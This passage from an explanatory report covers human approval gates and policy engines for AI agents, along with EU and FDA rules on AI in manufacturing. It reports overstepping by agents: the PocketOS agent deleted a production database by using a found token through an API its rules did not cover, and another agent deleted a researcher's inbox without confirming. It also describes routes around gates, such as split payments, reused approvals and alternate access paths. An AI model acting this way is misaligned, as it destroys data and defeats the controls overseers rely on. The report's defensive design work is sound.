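Manufacturers could reduce some of these problems by writing new test cases after the model's training had finished, and by running their own copy of the model so that the supplier could not change it. The second and third problems are harder to solve. Drapeau also points out that people give different answers on different days, and that the industry deals with this by training them and testing their work. He proposes testing a particular person, with a particular version of a system, on a particular task.

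Requiring a person to approve each output would not be enough. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a drug company whose AI tool proposed a risk level for each manufacturing incident. The quality team approved the proposals one at a time, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the company compared several months of results, they found the tool had rated every incident at one site as medium or low risk, including some that should have been high.

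The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while the other site packaged medicines. It looked for words such as "sterile" and gave a lower rating when it did not find them. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

The draft received about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026), and regulators at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had not taken a position on the industry's request by February 2026. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's inspectors' group, said in an interview that the drafters could keep a rule based on whether a model's output varies or move to one based on how the model affects patients and products (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

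The agency reopened the question at a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) lists the questions it put to experts, including whether some critical decisions would remain unsuitable for generative AI whatever the safeguards. The agency also invited academics and other regulators, but speakers from industry and professional associations led all six topics on the first day, according to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026). The drafters reviewed the contributions in private on the second day.

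Annex 22 was still a draft when Bhandari's article appeared on November 4, 2026. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) set a target of giving the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026.

The industry is right that variable output is a poor measure of danger. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and a language model that searches old incident reports for an engineer may do little harm. But an inspector can easily check whether a factory uses a language model. Under a risk-based rule, the inspector would have to examine the manufacturer's argument that its use of the model is safe, and the manufacturer has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

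### The Purolea case

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already used an older rule against a drug maker that relied on AI agents. On April 2, 2026, it sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs. The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents wrote product specifications, procedures, and the master records with instructions for making and checking each batch.

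A specification is much like the boiler's 10-bar limit, because it sets in advance which batches staff will accept. An agent that writes a specification without review can therefore influence every later decision to release a batch, even if a person signs each release.

FDA found that the company had broken 21 CFR 211.22(c) by failing to check that the agents' documents were accurate and met the manufacturing rules. That regulation makes a drug company's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting specifications and procedures that affect its products. It predates today's AI agents by decades and does not mention AI. The quality unit had also failed to make sure someone reviewed the batch records before the company released its drugs.

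The company had not carried out process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When investigators pointed this out, the company said it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. A reviewer who checked only what the agent had written could have missed the same gap, because noticing it required independent knowledge of the rules.

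AI was only one of the company's problems. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the company had not tested its finished products for harmful microbes. The letter therefore does not show that AI made any product dangerous. Its findings are also those of a regulator, not a court. The company has stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from the quality unit must review and clear the agent's output.

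### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This differs from an approval gate, where a person must approve an action before the system takes it. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The supplier must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

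In most cases, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. An AI system could shut a valve by itself if people could oversee it well enough for the risk. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, where at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

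AI safety systems can count as high-risk under Annex I or Annex III of the Act. Annex I applies to AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Lifts and medical devices can fall into this group. Annex III includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introductory text gives water-pressure monitoring as an example.

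An agent that only collects inspection records for a waterworks engineer may fall outside the second group, because the Act exempts some preparatory work that poses no significant risk. The delivery company's agent is probably outside both groups, because it is not part of the van and managing a company's own fleet is different from managing road traffic. Article 14 would therefore probably not require a mechanic's approval before the van returned to service, even if the accident happened in Europe.

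The EU has postponed these duties. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028, to AI in the Annex I products, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. A water company that installs a high-risk AI system today does not yet have to comply with Article 14, but other safety laws still apply.

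### Reporting a dangerous product

Some safety duties have short deadlines, so waiting for approval can itself be dangerous. Companies that make, import, distribute or sell consumer products in the United States must report certain hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. The 24 hours start when a company has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that, for example, a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury. If the company is unsure, it may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days.

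Under 16 CFR 1115.12, a company should not wait until it is certain that a product is defective before reporting it. The rule also allows the company to report without admitting a defect, or while denying one. Suppose an AI agent working for a kettle importer finds three complaints that a handle broke and boiling water spilled. The importer can describe the complaints in its report and add that it does not accept that the kettle is defective. It doesn't have to decide who was at fault before it reports, although the facts in the report could still matter in a lawsuit.

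The accident rule for drivers of US government vehicles similarly separates facts from fault. The importer's agent could draft the kettle report with a denial that a lawyer approved in advance, so nobody has to negotiate the wording on the day.

Someone has to judge whether three broken handles are enough to require a report, and a careless report could give the regulator wrong facts. A person can make that judgement without much delay if the company plans for it. There is still a reasonable argument for also letting the agent send the report, because a mistaken report, like mistakenly holding a van, does not expose anyone to a hazard.

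Suppose instead that the importer sends the draft to a product manager, then a safety engineer, then a lawyer, and each takes three working days, so the report goes out after nine. If the complaints were serious enough to report on the first day, the importer has missed the deadline by more than a week. If it sells 200 kettles a day, it has also sold 1,800 more in that time.

The regulator can seek penalties of up to $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. In 2023, the exercise-equipment company Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million, partly because it had not promptly reported a hazard with one of its treadmills. When it did report the hazard, it already knew of more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects being pulled under the treadmill, including one in which a child died.

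The importer could not avoid the deadline by leaving complaints in an agent's queue. The regulator treats a company as knowing what it would have learned if it had investigated complaints with reasonable care. It is less clear whether a company counts as knowing something as soon as its agent reads it, because the rules refer to information received by an employee who could understand its importance. But the agent's records would show when it found the three complaints, and the regulator could compare that time with the date of the report.

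The importer could avoid most of the delay by sending the draft to all three people at once, authorising one of them to decide within a few hours, and naming a substitute in case that person does not answer. In the meantime, the agent could take the kettle off the website, but only the safety engineer could put it back on sale.

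## How does an approval gate work?

An approval gate is ordinary software that sits between an AI agent and the systems the agent acts on. In the van example, the agent proposes paying the other driver $18,400, and the gate holds the payment until the company's manager decides. The gate must determine whether a request needs approval and who may give it. Once the manager approves, it must also ensure that the company pays exactly what the manager saw, and only once.

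### From proposal to payment

The agent starts by issuing a tool call that contains the claim number, the amount, the driver's name and a bank account. The policy engine, which is separate from the AI model, intercepts this request before it reaches the payment system. It then follows steps like these:

```
when the agent proposes a tool call:
    request = the call with every detail filled in
    total   = paid on this claim + pending on this claim + request.amount

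    if a deny rule matches:    log it and stop
    if an allow rule matches:  run it once, log it and stop

    frozen   = exact copy of request + versions of evidence and rules
    approver = someone with authority for total who did not start the request
    answer   = ask approver about frozen, until the deadline

    if answer is "reject":     log it and stop
    if nobody answers:         go to the safe state, log it, ask a substitute
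    if answer is "approve":
        if evidence or rules differ from frozen:  log it and start again
        if this approval is already used:         log it and stop
        mark the approval as used, run frozen once, log the result
```

The $18,400 request is too large for the agent to pay alone, but below the $25,000 limit above which the agent may not agree to a settlement at all. The engine therefore freezes the request and sends it to the manager, because the claims handler can approve only up to $10,000. If the manager approves, the engine checks that nothing relevant has changed, makes the payment and records the result. It should also record the requests it blocks, since repeated attempts at a forbidden payment can be the first sign of a faulty agent.

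The gate is useless if the agent can pay without it, for example by using the company's online banking password. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a technical specification for such gates, defines an execution boundary as the last point at which something can still stop an action. The specification can't guarantee that every payment passes through that point, so the company has to ensure this itself, for example by setting up its payment system to accept requests only from the gate.

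### Deny, allow, then ask

The rules follow the order of a pattern that Huang and Zhou (2026) call an approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. Deny rules come first and override all others. Allow rules come second and let low-risk actions through, which keeps people from getting so many requests that they approve them by reflex. Everything else goes to a person. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do.

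The order in which the engine checks its rules matters when two rules match the same request. Suppose the company lets its agent pay towing bills of up to $500 but bars payments to accounts on a list of suspected fraudsters. A $300 towing bill from a listed account matches both rules. If the engine checked the allow rules first, it would approve the payment.

Sending everything else to a person works only if that person understands the request. If someone connects the agent to a new accounting tool, the manager may receive a request to change a field they have never heard of, and may approve it just to clear the queue. IMDA recommends the stricter default of denying any new type of action until the company has a policy for approving it. That seems right for tools that change something, but requests to use a tool that only looks up information, such as the weather, could reasonably go to a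 person.

Allow rules can also cover more than their author intended. IMDA describes a safeguard in CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent. An engineer may have allowed a command that fetches documentation from a website. If a later command begins the same way but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. Similarly, a claims department's rule that allows payments to its usual repair shop should not cover a payment to the same shop at a new bank account.

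Larger companies need to decide who can change the rules. Wu and colleagues separate a root policy from an operational policy, which can add requirements but cannot remove or weaken those in the root policy. The delivery company could put the manager's and insurer's limits in the root policy. The claims team could add a rule that someone must phone a payee before paying them for the first time, but could not raise the handler's limit during a busy week.

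A rule can also allow an action subject to conditions. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a policy engine that returns a decision with a list of obligations, such as getting a person's approval or notifying someone. For the $18,400 payment, the engine could return "allow" with obligations to get the manager's approval and notify the insurer.

Some gates calculate the risk of each request instead of relying on fixed rules. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business software system with 85 tools in which every request goes through six steps. The system checks the request's format, whether the agent's role may use the tool, and whether it may do so on this record. It then assesses the risk, suspends the request for approval if the risk is too high, and finally carries it out.

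Each tool has a basic risk level, which rises by one if the action affects more than ten records or is irreversible, and falls by one if the action affects a single record. These adjustments suit a company that manages shops, but would work badly for claims. A final settlement with one injured driver is irreversible and affects one record, so the two adjustments cancel out. None of the adjustments depends on the amount of money involved. A claims department that copied this system would need to add an adjustment for the amount and remove the reduction for single records, because nearly every harmful claim decision concerns one person.

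### Approving one exact payment

Suppose the manager approves the payment at 3:00. At 3:05 an email that appears to be from the other driver gives new bank details, and the agent updates the request. If the manager's approval covers "the payment on this claim", it would still apply after the change, and the company may send $18,400 to a fraudster.

The fix is for the approval to cover an exact request. Before asking the manager, the engine fills in all the details and writes them in a standard form, so that "$18,400" and "18400.00" count as the same amount. It can then calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single digit of the request, and store it with the approval. If the request that reaches the payment system has a different hash, the engine blocks the payment and starts again. Pan and Hou's system similarly saves a copy of a request's details when it suspends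 the request.

Ordinary payment security does not solve this problem. Das (2026), in *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement*, points out that a signed payment message can be valid while the payment is wrong. The signature confirms which channel the message came through, but not that anyone authorised paying this amount to this person.

Freezing the request doesn't make it correct either. If the false bank details arrived at 2:55, the manager would approve them and the gate would keep them unchanged. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their specification cannot establish whether the evidence is true. The company needs a separate check, such as calling the driver on the number from the original accident report.

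The manager may want to change the request rather than accept or reject it. IMDA suggests letting people edit complicated proposals before they approve them. If the manager changes the amount to $16,000, the engine should treat this as a new request and check it against the rules again. The manager can approve the new request immediately, and the record will show what they changed.

IMDA also advises keeping approval requests short and including the risk or a confidence score. Pan and Hou give some evidence that such scores can be useful. In their system, tools with a confidence score above 0.8 succeeded 91% of the time, against 48% for those below 0.6. A manager could use the scores to decide which requests to read most carefully, but a high score would be a poor reason to skip one, because high-scoring tools still failed 9% of the time.

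### Approvals that are old, reused or self-given

Evidence can become outdated between approval and payment. The manager may approve the payment on Monday, but the company might not send it until Thursday. If the repair shop withdraws its estimate on Wednesday, the approved figure no longer has any support. Wu and colleagues' design therefore checks the evidence again just before the payment goes out. It classifies each required item as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and counts only valid evidence.

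The company should list the items in the evidence file that cancel an approval if they change, such as the repair estimate, the medical report and the bank details. Other changes to the file should leave the approval in place. If every new document cancelled the approval, an agent that kept adding photographs could delay the payment indefinitely.

An agent can accidentally use one approval twice. Suppose the gate sends the payment, but the connection drops before the bank confirms it. The agent tries again, and the driver is paid twice, for a total of $36,800. To prevent this, the engine can make each approval valid for one use. It can also attach the same reference number, called an idempotency key, to the original request and every retry, so that the bank recognises the second request as a duplicate.

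The engine has to check that an approval is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of a request that arrive at the same moment could both pass the check. Wu and colleagues tested this with a small program that simulates money transfers. In each of 100 tests, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use one approval, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 tests, an attempt to cancel an approval coincided with an attempt to use it, and the approval always ended in a valid state. Wu and colleagues say these results do not show that the program is ready for real use.

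A single-use approval can leave the driver unpaid if the engine marks it as used and then crashes before contacting the bank. After every attempt, the engine should look for the payment in the bank's records and tell a person if it isn't there. Pan and Hou's system has a similar check: a tool rereads the affected record after an action and compares it with what the agent intended.

A dishonest manager could tell the agent to pay a friend's inflated claim and then approve the payment. The log would show that the agent proposed the payment and the manager approved it, which looks like a check by two independent parties. The gate therefore has to record who is behind each request. IMDA advises companies to record whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular user. If the manager started the request, someone else with authority to approve $18,400 should approve it. In a small company,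 that may have to be the owner.

### Splitting the claim

Suppose the company had given the handler separate limits of $10,000 for vehicle repairs and $15,000 for injuries. The $6,400 repair bill and the $12,000 injury payment would each be within its limit, so the handler could pay the full $18,400 without the manager seeing it. An agent that creates one payment for each invoice would routinely split the claim this way, even if nobody intended it.

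The usual fix is a cumulative limit per claim, which is why the pseudocode calculates a total before it applies any rules. When the agent proposes the $12,000 payment, the engine adds the $6,400 already paid, compares the $18,400 total with the handler's overall limit of $10,000, and sends the request to the manager. The engine also has to count pending payments, because otherwise the agent could submit both parts at once, before the company has paid either.

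Payments for one accident can still exceed a per-claim limit without approval if someone opens two claims for it. The engine can reduce this risk by also adding up payments for each accident and each payee. But every extra total produces some pointless approvals. For example, if the company has already paid $9,900 on a claim, a $200 towing bill will need the manager's approval.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses a comparable limit for its own payroll, according to IMDA. Before each monthly run, its human resources director authorises an agent to pay out no more than the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against that authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The agent could still pay one employee too much and another too little without exceeding the total, so the company also sets limits on individual expense claims.

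### When nobody answers

Every gate needs a deadline, because approvers go on holiday, fall ill or miss messages. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when the people who supervise the agent are unreachable. That works well for the $18,400 payment, because the company keeps the money and a substitute can approve the payment the next day.

However, a missed deadline must not become a refusal of the claim, because refusal is an adverse decision and nobody has made it. The gate should leave the claim open, pass the request to the substitute and tell the driver about the delay. If the request keeps expiring, the driver is waiting because the company has a staffing problem, so someone should monitor how many requests expire and how long claimants wait.

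Denying by default can be dangerous when the request would remove a hazard. Suppose the delivery company required approval before its agent could take a van off the road. On Friday evening the agent finds the overdue brake inspection and asks the fleet manager, who has gone home. If the gate denies the request, the van goes out on Saturday with the inspection still overdue.

When an approval request times out, the gate should therefore move to the safe state for that type of action. If the request was for a payment, the money stays in the account. If it was about a van with a suspected fault, the van goes to the yard. A request to return the van to service should expire and leave the van there.

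### How large should a payment be before a person checks it?

A company may want its agent to make small payments without a person's approval. To choose the limit, it can compare the cost of a review with the loss that the review prevents on average. Let

- *p* be the chance that the agent's payment is wrong
- *d* be the chance that the reviewer catches the error
- *L* be the loss if the error gets through
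- *c* be the cost of the review.

A review prevents an average loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *L* > *c* / (*p* × *d*).

Suppose 2% of payments are wrong, reviewers catch half of the errors, and a review costs $40. The threshold is then $40 / (0.02 × 0.5) = $4,000. Reviewing the $18,400 payment prevents an average loss of $184, well above the $40 cost. Reviewing a $1,000 payment prevents an average loss of only $10.

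This calculation treats the whole payment as lost whenever the agent makes a mistake. If a typical mistake costs only half the payment, the threshold doubles to $8,000. The cost of a review should also include the claimant's wait. If the delay costs the claimant $60, *c* becomes $100 and the original threshold rises to $10,000. Reviewers also sometimes stop correct payments. If they wrongly stop 1% of those, at a cost of $200 each, every review costs about $2 more and the original threshold rises to about $4,200.

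The formula justifies fewer reviews when reviewers are careless. If a tired manager catches only 10% of errors, the threshold rises from $4,000 to $20,000, and the formula no longer supports reviewing the $18,400 payment. The payment is as risky as before, but the review is less useful, so the company should usually try to improve the review before deciding to do without it.

The result also depends heavily on *p*. If an agent's payments were wrong 9% of the time, the rate at which Pan and Hou's high-confidence tools failed, the threshold would be about $900. This comparison is rough because a failed tool call is often harmless, but it shows why a company should measure its agent's error rate on its own claims.

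The threshold also works only if the agent pays the claimant in full. If the agent offers $300 on a $10,000 claim, the gate should use the $9,700 shortfall as the potential loss, or treat the offer as an adverse decision and send it to a person.

### Why this doesn't work for admissions and safety

An email that admits fault contains no amount for the engine to compare with a threshold. The sentence "our driver braked too late" might cost the company nothing, or $35,000 in insurance cover if the claim grows as in the earlier example. It could also affect claims by passengers who have not yet come forward. When the agent writes the email, any value the company put into the formula for *L* would be a guess.

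The same problem is more serious for safety decisions. Suppose again that an accident caused by bad brakes costs $2 million and that a reviewer catches half of the dangerous cases. If 1 in 1,000 of the vans that the agent wants to release would have such an accident, each review prevents an average loss of $1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the average falls to $10. A $40 review is worthwhile at the first rate but not at the second, and the company would need years of records to find out which rate was right.

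There is also a moral objection to using the formula for safety. A company that skips a review of a small payment mostly risks its own money, but skipping a brake check to save $40 puts other people at risk of injury.

Gates for these decisions should therefore depend on the category of the action. Every request to return a van to service goes to a qualified person, whatever the van is worth, and the agent never sends a message about fault outside the company. Software can easily recognise a request to return a van to service, but an admission of fault in ordinary text is much harder to detect.

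### Evidence for a higher threshold

If the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, the threshold in the example rises from $4,000 to $8,000. However, a few months without any mistakes is often weak evidence that the error rate has fallen.

Suppose the true error rate is 1%. The chance that 300 independent cases are all correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A company that finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but it cannot claim with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.5% or 0.1%. For *n* cases with no errors, the upper limit is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this limit is about 3/*n*, the same rule used in the brake example.

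| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | $4,000 |
| 300 | 1% | $8,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | $16,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | $40,000 |

If the company finds one error, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the company needs about 475 cases, including the one with the error, to support a rate below 1%.

The rule also assumes that an auditor notices every error. The company might prefer to count the payments its managers have already approved, since that requires no extra reviews. But if managers catch only half of the errors, 300 reviews without a problem support only "below 2%", the same figure the company started with. It would need 600 such reviews, or 300 audits by people who check the original evidence and find nearly every error.

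Special audits may not be worth the money. If the true error rate is 1%, reviewing a $6,000 payment costs $40 and prevents an average loss of $30, so skipping the review saves $10. With 200 such payments a year, the company saves $2,000, but auditing 300 cases at $40 each costs $12,000. A small company might do better to leave the threshold alone.

The 300 cases also have to resemble the payments the company wants to stop reviewing. A clean record on $500 windscreen claims is weak evidence about $7,000 injury claims. Cases from a single hailstorm are not independent, because the agent may handle all of them correctly for the same reason and then fail on the next type of damage. If the supplier changes the AI model, the company should start counting again. After raising the threshold, it should keep auditing a random sample of payments below the new limit, since it will otherwise have no way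 to discover a rise in the error rate.

### Official guidance on checkpoints

IMDA's framework recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, including those that may trigger liability; irreversible actions; unusual behaviour; and anything above a limit set by the user, such as a purchase amount. An admission of fault is clearly a high-stakes action. IMDA's example of unusual behaviour is a delivery route twice as long as the median. Similarly, a claims department could require a person to approve a $3,000 repair payment if similar repairs usually cost $1,500, even though the payment is below the $4,000 threshold.

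IMDA's category of irreversible actions is too broad for a claims department to apply literally. Its examples include sending communications and making payments, so a handler would have to approve every acknowledgement letter and every $20 refund. Elsewhere, the framework describes agents that need approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, but a company that follows it still has to choose that amount.

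In July 2026, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a more technical design for financial companies. MAS developed it with eight companies, including JPMorganChase, Visa and the insurer Manulife, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Fintech News Singapore lists settling insurance claims among SAFR's intended uses.

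Under SAFR, software checks every decision an agent makes before it is carried out, and only some decisions go to a person. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the software first confirms the agent's identity and then compares the proposed action with the company's rules. It can deny the action, send it to a person, carry it out, or carry it out and flag it for monitoring. It records each decision in a log that people can add to but not secretly change.

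The flagged outcome would suit a $300 towing payment, because the company can recover from a mistake that someone finds the next day, but it would not suit a letter about fault.

Companies can build SAFR into the agent, which then produces a record before each action, or put a gateway in front of their other systems to intercept the agent's requests. The gateway seems safer for claims because it can stop a request even if a faulty agent has produced no record. Baker McKenzie (2026) emphasises that SAFR is not regulatory guidance and does not indicate what future guidance will require. In August, MAS told Singapore's parliament that its broader guidelines on AI risk, which it was still finalising, would cover agents.

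The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in June. The draft recommended human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, GMA News reported. Under the final guidance of October 15, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval and supervise higher-risk uses more closely, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

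The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for claims departments because the easiest way to set an agent's limit is to copy a junior handler's. The handler's $10,000 limit is based on the mistakes the company has seen junior handlers make, and an agent may make different ones.

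Manulife argued in its response to the FSB's consultation that meaningful oversight does not always require a person to review every output. Manulife has an interest in cheaper oversight, but the threshold calculation supports its argument when payments are small. The argument is weaker for liability admissions and safety decisions, where a company can't reliably estimate the loss.

### Which designs have companies tested?

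| Design | What it contributes | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Single-use approval of one exact action | Tested on a small program that simulates money transfers |
| Pan and Hou | Six checks and a risk level that changes with the request | Running in a business software system with 85 tools |
| SAFR | Four outcomes for every proposed action | Companies have tried it in payments, wealth management and client services |
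| Tencent's CodeBuddy | Allow, ask and deny rules, with new approval for suspicious commands | Tencent's engineers use it |
| Terminal 3's payroll agent | A ceiling on total payments, enforced by hardware | The company uses it for its own payroll |
| Huang and Zhou | The deny, allow, ask order | A classification of designs, with descriptive case studies |
| Raghav and colleagues | Decisions with obligations attached | Proposed, with a method for evaluating it |
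| Das | Payment instructions tied to what someone authorised | Proposed |

The amount of evidence for these approval gates varies widely. Wu and colleagues tested a narrow property, whether one approval could produce two payments, and reported exactly what happened. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that companies have tested SAFR in several areas, but claims settlement is not among them. Tencent and Terminal 3 use their systems in their own work, which shows that companies can work with such gates, but not how many bad requests the gates stop.

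A company can test many of these properties itself in a copy of its payment system that moves no real money. Its staff can approve a payment and then change one digit of the account number, send the approved request twice, withdraw a repair estimate after the approval, or split one claim across two invoices. They can also ask the agent to start a payment for a manager and see whether the gate lets that manager approve it. These tests are worth repeating whenever someone changes the rules or connects the agent to a new tool.

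## How are prohibited actions defined and enforced?

A policy engine can check a payment against a limit, but it can't check "never admit liability" the same way because that rule contains no number. Even two careful claims handlers could disagree about whether a particular email breaks it.

### What must a prohibition state?

A usable prohibition states the forbidden act, the objects and amounts it covers, any exceptions, who may change it, and what the agent should do instead. The delivery company's rule on settlements could read: "The agent may not agree to pay more than $25,000 on one claim, including earlier and pending payments. There are no exceptions. Only the owner may change the limit, after consulting the insurer. If a claim may exceed the limit, the agent sends the evidence file to the manager."

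A testable version of "never admit liability" needs more detail:

- The agent may not tell anyone outside the company, or imply, who was or was not to blame for an accident.
- The rule covers claims of any size, and every email, letter, text message, phone call, web form and attachment.
- The agent may use sentences that the company's lawyer has approved word for word, and may report evidence about fault to the company's own staff.
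- Only the lawyer and the manager, acting together, may change the rule. The agent must ignore permission from anyone else, including a claimant.
- If someone asks about fault, the agent replies "A colleague will answer your question" and passes the message to the claims handler.

This version also covers denials. If the rule banned only admissions of fault, the agent could write "your own speeding caused the collision", even if the company had no evidence of speeding. The rule also doesn't permit the agent to lie. If the other driver asks whether the van's brake inspection was overdue, the agent may not answer "no" and instead sends the approved reply.

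| Message to the other driver | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We have received your repair estimate." | Allowed | It concerns a document, not blame |
| "We take full responsibility for the delay in replying." | Allowed | The company accepts blame for a late letter, not for the accident |
| "Our van should have stopped in time." | Forbidden | It blames the company without using words like "fault" or "liable" |
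| "Yes", in reply to "So your driver caused this?" | Forbidden | The driver's question turns one word into an admission |
| "You were driving too fast." | Forbidden | It blames the other driver |
| "The van's brake inspection was overdue." | On the line | It is a fact, but the reader may infer fault |
| "We have since retrained our driver." | On the line | It suggests that the driver did something wrong |
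| "We will pay for your hire car while we investigate." | On the line | It may be goodwill, or a sign that the company accepts blame |

The company can forbid the agent from sending anything borderline, since a person can still send it. To find more borderline cases, it could ask two employees to each mark which of the same 100 old emails break the rule, and add an example to the rule wherever they disagree.

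### Instructions to the model

The easiest place to put a rule is in the AI model's instructions. These can cover anything that can be put into words, including hints and tone, but they do not guarantee that the agent will comply.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its main database this way in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which took nine seconds and removed the live database and backups stored on it.

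The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for managing code, unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the volume through the hosting company's API, an interface for other software, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Crane concluded that system prompts, which are a model's standing instructions, "are advisory, not enforcing." That conclusion doesn't depend on the agent's list, which may not show why the agent acted.

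The hosting company, Railway, confirmed the main facts. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found an access token, which works like a password for software, on the user's machine. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit tokens. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours, while its API carried them out immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and added the same delay to the API. Either a narrower token or the delay would have contained the mistake, regardless of the agent's instructions.

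An agent can also lose an instruction. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox. According to *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the accountancy body ICAEW, Yue had tested the agent on a small inbox, but her real one was so large that the agent lost the instruction. A claims agent could similarly follow a rule on a ten-page file but lose it on a 900-page one.

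Instructions are still worth writing, because they help agents do permitted work correctly. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that combines instructions with blocks and approval gates. On 27 customer-service tasks based on health insurance, the system raised task completion from 75% to 100% with one model and from 81% to 96% with another. In a separate test on office tasks, the gains came largely from telling the agent which questions to decline, which tools were unreliable and which steps to follow. Neither test measured how often the agent did something forbidden.

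### Withheld tools and the policy engine

A company gets a firmer guarantee if it withholds the tools and passwords that an action requires. An agent that cannot reach the fleet database cannot mark a van as available. The guarantee fails if the agent has another route, as the PocketOS agent did. For example, the delivery company's agent can send email without an email tool if it can use a browser in which the handler is logged in to the claims mailbox. The company should search everything the agent can read for stored passwords, and try to perform the forbidden action using only the agent's access.

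Withholding a tool doesn't work if the agent needs it for something else. The delivery company wants its agent to pay towing bills, so the agent needs a payment tool. A policy engine then has to separate permitted payments from forbidden ones. The engine can guarantee that every tool call passing through it satisfies the written rules, as long as the facts it checks are correct. If someone enters a $30,000 settlement as $3,000, the engine will check the wrong number against the limit.

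A check on outgoing text is the last chance to stop an admission of liability. If the text must exactly match an approved message, the check guarantees the wording. If software has to judge what the text means, the company can measure its error rate but can't guarantee that it will judge any particular message correctly.

### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

A list of forbidden actions allows everything that nobody thought to ban. If a delivery company bans admissions of fault by email and then connects its agent to a text-messaging service, the agent can admit fault by text. A list of permitted actions would prevent this, but it can also block harmless actions. The agent couldn't use the new service even to confirm an appointment until someone added that use.

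Companies can combine the two. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, present a policy engine that allows a tool call only if

*at least one permit applies, and every requirement is met, and no prohibition applies, and every check runs without an error.*

In the earlier example of the $300 towing bill, the company could also require the invoice to be in the evidence file. If the list of suspected fraudsters is offline, the engine blocks the payment because it cannot check whether the garage is on the list. The engine blocks unlisted actions by default, but a prohibition is still useful because it applies even if someone later writes a careless permit for "all payments to garages".

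A short list of permitted actions can prevent an agent from completing ordinary tasks. Sankar and colleagues tested agents that were allowed only to read a customer's own records and public data. When the user directly asked for something harmful, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents also completed only 12.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 53.1%, because many of those tasks involved changing something. In the telecoms part of the test, where ordinary tasks required no changes, the restriction did not reduce the share completed. An agent that only collects evidence is closer to the telecoms case, so a short permitted list should suit it.

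### Do policy engines work?

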